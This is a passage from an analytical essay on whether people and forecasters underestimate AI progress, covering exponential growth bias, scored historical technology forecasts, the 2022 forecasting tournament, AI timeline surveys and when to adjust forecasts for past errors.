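Newer research gives examples of people overestimating AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people used AI on simple tasks more often than a separate group expected to use it. People overestimated the benefit, since AI saved no detectable time and those who worked without it reported slightly less mental effort. This finding concerns the usefulness of current tools, so someone could overestimate those tools and still underestimate the next five years of progress. But it is evidence against the idea that the public simply underestimates AI.

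*Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people judge AI by the features of a task that matter for human performance. If so, they could err in both directions for reasons unrelated to compounding. Someone who sees a model solve a hard mathematics problem may trust it too much with easy ones, while someone who sees it fail at an easy task may conclude that hard ones are far out of reach.

Meikle's dissertation contains a forecast that was too fast. He asked Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and said 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. Meikle presented the gap as a sign that the cars' early arrival would surprise the public, but 2025 has passed and people still drive almost all of those miles.

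### The end of history illusion

Writers who think people underrate change sometimes cite a different psychological finding, from *The End of History Illusion* (2013). Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. People of every age reported more change than slightly younger people predicted. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert now by their favourite band from ten years ago.

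The comparison may exaggerate the illusion. Suppose everyone's sociability score moves by one point over a decade and is equally likely to rise or fall. People looking back would correctly report a change of one point. But they wouldn't know which way their score will move next, so their most accurate single guess for the future is today's score. The researchers would then record an average change of one point in the past and none in the future, even though everybody expected to change. People may also misremember what they used to be like. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against an American study that had measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart, and the predicted changes were still smaller than the measured ones. But personality test scores vary a little from one sitting to the next, which makes measured change look larger than it is.

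Even a perfect study of this kind would provide little evidence about whether people underestimate technological change, because a person can expect to like the same music in 2036 and also expect technology to be very different by then.

### From the laboratory to forecasts

The size of the bias depends on how fast the quantity grows. If world output grows by 3% a year, someone who expects it to rise by a constant amount each year will underestimate output in 2050 by less than a quarter. If an AI time horizon of one hour doubles every four months, it will reach 512 hours after three years, but someone who expects it to rise by an hour every four months will predict ten. So the bias could badly mislead people about AI while hardly affecting their view of the economy.

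Exponential growth bias can mislead people only if they rely on intuition. The usual charts of AI's progress give doubling times and have a logarithmic axis. The bias doesn't affect a researcher who uses a ruler to extend the straight line on such a chart, or an economist who calculates 3% growth by multiplying by 1.03. Readers may still have trouble with these charts. *Highlights in psychology* summarises an experiment from *Is my visualization better than yours?*, in which ordinary axes misled people about where exponential growth was heading, but logarithmic axes caused more mistakes when people described the graph. A short mathematics lesson helped with both problems.

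Participants in these experiments were also given growth assumptions of the kind that forecasters dispute. Schonger and Sele told students that cases grew by 26% a day, and Timmers and Wagenaar asked what would happen if nothing stopped the trend, so a low answer was a mistake. Nobody knows whether AI will keep improving at its present rate until 2035, and a low forecast may reflect a belief that chips, money or ideas will run short. To show that a forecaster has the bias, one would have to find that they accept the growth rate and the period but still underestimate the result.

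### The first weeks of Covid-19

Believers in rapid AI progress often cite the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, as Julian Schrittwieser did in his argument from AI's measured trends. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* describes how experts quoted in the press cautioned against alarm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China, while people who followed the growth rate expected it to spread worldwide. The comparison illustrates that when something is doubling quickly, its current size is poor evidence of how large it will become.

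The United States had fewer than 100 known COVID-19 cases at the start of March 2020, over 1,000 about a week later, and over 10,000 a week after that, according to *Mathematic modeling of COVID-19 in the United States*. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast asked people to estimate the case totals for the previous five days, which were already public. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

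Simple extrapolation worked well over short periods. In *Prediction of Epidemics Trend of COVID-19 in Bangladesh*, a forecast with a constant growth rate matched the recorded cases from 9 to 14 April 2020. But if American cases had kept growing tenfold each week, they would have exceeded the country's population of about 330 million before the end of April, when there were actually about a million confirmed cases. People had begun to stay at home, and governments had closed schools and businesses, so each infected person passed the virus to fewer others. Wider testing had also caused part of the earlier rise. A forecaster in March needed the growth rate to predict the next fortnight, but predicting May depended more on knowing how people would react.

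Epidemiologists also knew why cases were doubling, since each infected person was infecting several more. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for the virus. People's reactions may also affect the two trends differently. Alarm about the virus slowed its spread, whereas success in AI has so far attracted more money and computing power, which help sustain the trend. That could reverse if governments restrict AI or investors lose confidence in it.

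## How past forecasts of technology and AI turned out

Professional forecasters can use a calculator, so exponential growth bias need not affect them. Comparing their old forecasts with what happened is a more direct test of whether they expect too little change. In the older collections of forecasts that researchers have scored, many of the predicted changes never happened. Recent forecasts of AI's test scores, by contrast, have been clearly too low.

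### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to grade the forecasts on a five-point scale. A forecast passed if its average grade was "a good prediction" or better, as Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. About 45% passed. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, so Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considers them hugely overconfident.

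Other studies have found very different success rates. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Experts judged whether a working system existed anywhere in the world, and could give partial credit. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, judged dates more strictly. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a follow-up that Open Philanthropy commissioned, was also stricter about dates and included subjects such as population and the economy.

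| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Panel's average grade | 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | A working system exists | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technologies 11 or more years ahead | Right date, within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts 10 or more years ahead | Right date, within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |

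Much of the spread in success rates comes from how the forecasts were graded. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a robot scout by 2020. Under the 30% rule, the robot had to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail because the robot came too early, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success. The rule also allows more error for longer forecasts, with three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. So although Mullins found almost the same success rate at all distances, forecasters did not necessarily date distant events as precisely as near ones.

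Many old forecasts are also too vague to grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer had beaten the world champion by then, but it is unclear whether that counts. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and there is usually no simple rival forecast to compare theirs with. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser found that comparison unconvincing and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from these exercises.

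Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about physical things. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, and no more than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 0.87 for technologies such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

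In Mullins's collection, forecasts from quantitative trends also did better than those from expert opinion, with 48% succeeding compared with 16%. This is some support for extrapolating trends rather than asking experts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the comparison may show only that this study was unusually poor. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18%, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of either steady or explosive growth.

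### Revolutions that nobody listed

These success rates cannot show whether forecasters expected too little change overall. They cover only predicted innovations, so they can reveal overestimates but not the innovations that forecasters failed to imagine. If 45 of 100 predicted innovations arrive, along with 70 equally important ones that nobody predicted, the forecaster has overestimated most of the listed technologies but underestimated change as a whole. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that forecasters missed, and call this a profound limitation.

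Some well-known technology forecasts were too optimistic, and others were too pessimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that such forecasts are far too optimistic, since people don't live in underwater cities or commute by helicopter. But it adds that mobile phones surprised even some of their inventors, and that Ken Olsen, who led a major computer company, doubted the need for computers. Nobody has a complete list of important inventions, with a forecast for each, that would show which error was more common.

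The research firm Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, which it found by searching about a third of their non-fiction. Karnofsky, who asked for the study, wanted people who had thought about the future but were famous as novelists rather than for having been right. The results below, from his *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead and leave out those too ambiguous to score. "Difficult" predictions were those that went well beyond the trends or common opinion of the time.

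| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Share correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three writers it scored "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

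Karnofsky argues that a record like Asimov's is good enough to justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously, especially since far more work has gone into them than into his. Taking them seriously is reasonable, because a forecast with even a modest chance of being right can matter if the stakes are high. The claim that the extra work makes them more reliable is harder to support, because Kahn and Wiener's book drew on five years of work at a research institute and its success rate was about the same as Asimov's.

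### Testing Amara's saying

Both kinds of error fit a popular saying, usually credited to the futurist Roy Amara, that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

Forecasts could be too high in the short term and too low in the long term if people were roughly right about the medium term but imagined steady progress, while the real effects compounded. Suppose a technology's effect doubles every two years, from 1 unit to 32 over a decade. Someone who predicts year ten correctly but assumes a straight line to it would expect about 13 units in year four, when the real figure is 4. Extending the line to year sixteen gives about 51 units, when the real figure is 256. Exponential growth bias alone would produce only the underestimate, because a person who extends today's slow pace is too low from the start.

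The scored forecasts offer little support for the saying. If it applied to dates, forecasters would tend to give dates that were too early for near events and too late for distant ones. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts of all kinds were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins found the same for forecasts of ten years or more, with no trend as forecasts looked further ahead.

However, these comparisons include only events that eventually happened. In Mullins's main analysis, 236 of 423 forecasts had a known date for the event. Many of the others predicted changes that had not come by 2018, and a comparison of dates leaves out those errors. Among the expert forecasts, only 19 of the 58 predicted events happened. Those 19 came about six years earlier than the experts had expected, which makes the experts look too cautious, although the small share of events that happened suggests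 they were too bold.

Kurzweil overestimated change more in the long run than in the short run, contrary to the saying that people overestimate it in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Graders judged about half of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 to be true or weakly true. Of his predictions for 2019, 52% were false outright, and the false and weakly false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one, according to Karnofsky. Kurzweil is one unusually bold forecaster, so his record doesn't refute the saying for everyone.

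Amara's saying is also about the size of a technology's effects, which none of these studies measured. People tend to quote it about technologies that became important, such as the internet, so the long-run effects were large almost by definition. With underwater cities, people overestimated the long-run effects as well as the short-run ones.

### The optimism of early AI research

AI researchers made some famously bad forecasts in the field's first two decades. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Critics of present forecasts often cite this record and add that people have been calling transformative AI imminent ever since.

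Muehlhauser reviewed the history and found it less repetitive than that. His summary, which Karnofsky quotes, says that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now commonly exaggerate what some of the best-known predictions implied. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop is a likely example. People often describe it as a plan to solve AI in one summer, but it predicted only "a significant advance" on one or more problems.

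After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. A second wave of enthusiasm in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied rules from specialists in a narrow subject. Companies hoped to sell these programs, which were not meant to match human intelligence in general.

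Karnofsky concludes that this history does not impose a massive burden of proof on careful forecasts today. That seems right. The early researchers knew each other and shared the same ideas, so their failures are closer to one large mistake than to dozens of independent ones. Still, Simon and the others who misjudged when AI would arrive were the people who knew most about the subject, and Muehlhauser is not certain he would have asked the right sceptical questions at the time.

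### The 2022 tournament

The best recent evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran in 2022. It collected probabilities from 169 people. Some were experts on the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", who had exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

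| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were far from independent, because one general improvement in language models could cause all of them. It is safer to treat them as roughly one surprise, to which the superforecasters had given about one chance in ten and the experts about one in four. That is good evidence that both groups were too cautious about AI. The evidence would be much stronger if the results were independent, because the chance of all four happening would then be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500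 by the experts'.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. These forecasters expected too little of software and too much of industries that had to build expensive equipment, which resembles the older difference between information technology and everything else.

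Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules across the resolved questions, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours simple rules. The result therefore supports starting from a trend when forecasting next year's AI scores, but not relying on it to forecast decades ahead.

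### Why the dates moved earlier

AI researchers' survey forecasts have moved earlier, as the tournament results would lead one to expect. Between large surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The time it takes to adopt a technology can't easily explain the 69-year gap between the two milestones. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same milestone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, so a single date from such a survey deserves little trust. The change between surveys is more informative because it compares answers to similar questions.

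Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on a panel that regularly answers new questions. The report defines artificial general intelligence as an AI system for sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

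Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Including that chance lowers the experts' probability for 2050 from 50% to about 40%. Interpolating between the adjusted probabilities for 2050 and 2065, the date they gave for a 75% chance, puts their date for an even chance in the late 2050s.

The panel answered a question about AI's overall impact twice, nine months apart, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average expectation for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the second round, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach at least level 9 by 2040, yet their dates for artificial general intelligence imply only about a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2039. The gap shows how much a forecast depends on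 the milestone, but the two answers may be consistent. AI might transform society without outperforming people in every office job, and the 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can raise.

In April and May 2026, the panel's experts expected the longest METR time horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Even METR's slower trend would have given about 3.7 hours by December, so the experts were forecasting a slight slowdown at a time when progress was speeding up.

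### Test scores and effects on the world

These underestimates are all about how well AI performs on tests. Forecasts of when AI will change daily life have often been too early instead, and driverless cars are the clearest example. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car in a ride-hailing service in 2021, but it abandoned the project in 2022.

Forecasters were less wrong about whether self-driving cars would exist. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. The date when a car first drives itself is very different from the date when most cars do. Kott and Perconti would count the first Waymo taxi as a success, but someone forecasting transport or employment needs the later date.

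Almost no forecasts of AI's effects on the whole economy have been scored. Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its academic partners collected such forecasts from 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, in a survey that ended in February 2026. It will take years to find out who was right. Until then, we can't assume that people who underestimated AI's olympiad results have also underestimated its effect on economic growth, because AI could pass tests sooner than they expect but raise output later.

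The scenario *AI 2027* is also too recent to judge on its main claims, because its decisive events are still to come. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the scenario, moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025, and that in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier.

### Which forecasts people remember

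Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on examples picked to show either that it is hopeless or that it works. The most memorable forecasts are also the most embarrassing. People repeat Simon's prediction about chess because it was wrong by thirty years, and they would probably have forgotten it if a computer had won in 1970.

Tournaments avoid this problem by fixing the questions in advance, but someone still has to choose them. In 2022, the organisers asked about tests on which language models were already improving. Researchers also tend to design a test when the best models fail it but a later version might plausibly pass. If rapid progress is more likely on such tests than on other tasks, then forecasters' record of underestimating it there doesn't show that they will also underestimate progress on, say, managing a hotel. This doesn't excuse their errors,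 because they knew which tests they were being asked about.

Forecasts of products have the opposite selection bias. Journalists asked about driverless cars in 2016 because companies were announcing them, and companies announce products when they are most hopeful. A collection of such forecasts would make people look too optimistic about technology in general.

### When to correct for past underestimates

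Suppose a group of forecasters gave a 10% chance to each of many unrelated events, and 25% of the events happened. If the same group gives a 10% chance to another event of that kind, an outsider should raise the estimate to about 25%. This triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3.

Now suppose the forecasters have seen their own record and have already tripled their odds, which brings their forecast to 25%. An outsider who triples the odds again gets 1 to 1, or 50%, and has counted the same evidence twice. This error is easy to make with AI because the record of underestimates is well known, including to the forecasters themselves.

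The researchers' median forecast moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the researchers who answered in 2023 had already taken it into account. Its release is therefore not a reason to expect another move of the same size, which would put the median at 2034.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* mentions the principle that people who update their beliefs correctly should not be able to predict the direction of their next update. Strictly, only the average change must be zero. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of reaching a milestone by some date may have an 80% chance of raising this to 22% next year, as long as there is also a 20% chance of a setback that lowers it to 12%. The forecast is then unbiased, even though it will probably rise slightly. A few upward revisions in a row are therefore weak evidence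 that a forecaster is too cautious.

Recent revisions give another reason not to assume that forecasts will keep moving in the same direction. The forecasters in that comparison mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, all but one of those who changed their dates moved them later, and everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. A reader who extrapolated from the pattern at the end of 2024 would have adjusted the dates in the wrong direction for the next year.

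Correcting a forecast makes more sense when the forecaster keeps using a method that has failed. In 1961, the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020) recounts that later editions repeated the analysis with a later date each time, and by 1980 the predicted date was between 2002 and 2012. Samuelson did not discuss the earlier misses. A reader who compared the editions had good reason to discount the new date, because it did not account for those misses.

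AI forecasters seem to have adjusted more than that. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much more cautious about AI than experts. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the institute's panel were slightly less cautious than the experts about time horizons. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030. The two groups of superforecasters may be different people. Even so, raising superforecasters' estimates now because of their errors in 2022 probably corrects for a bias that has shrunk or disappeared.

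A modest upward correction still seems reasonable for forecasts of measured skills over the next year or two, because the panel's forecast of time horizons was below the existing trend and AI nearly reached the forecast level within weeks. The correction should no longer be needed once forecasters start from the trend themselves. There is no similar reason to move the panel's 2050 date. None of the panel's long-range forecasts can be checked yet, and in the 2022 tournament the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views of risks over the rest of the century.

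The same rule applies to the failed forecasts of the 1960s. If those failures made experts more cautious after 1973, a critic who lowers the experts' later forecasts because of them is also counting the evidence twice. The critic would need to show that today's forecasters are still making Simon's mistake, for instance by treating success on a few well-defined problems as a sign that the rest will soon be solved.
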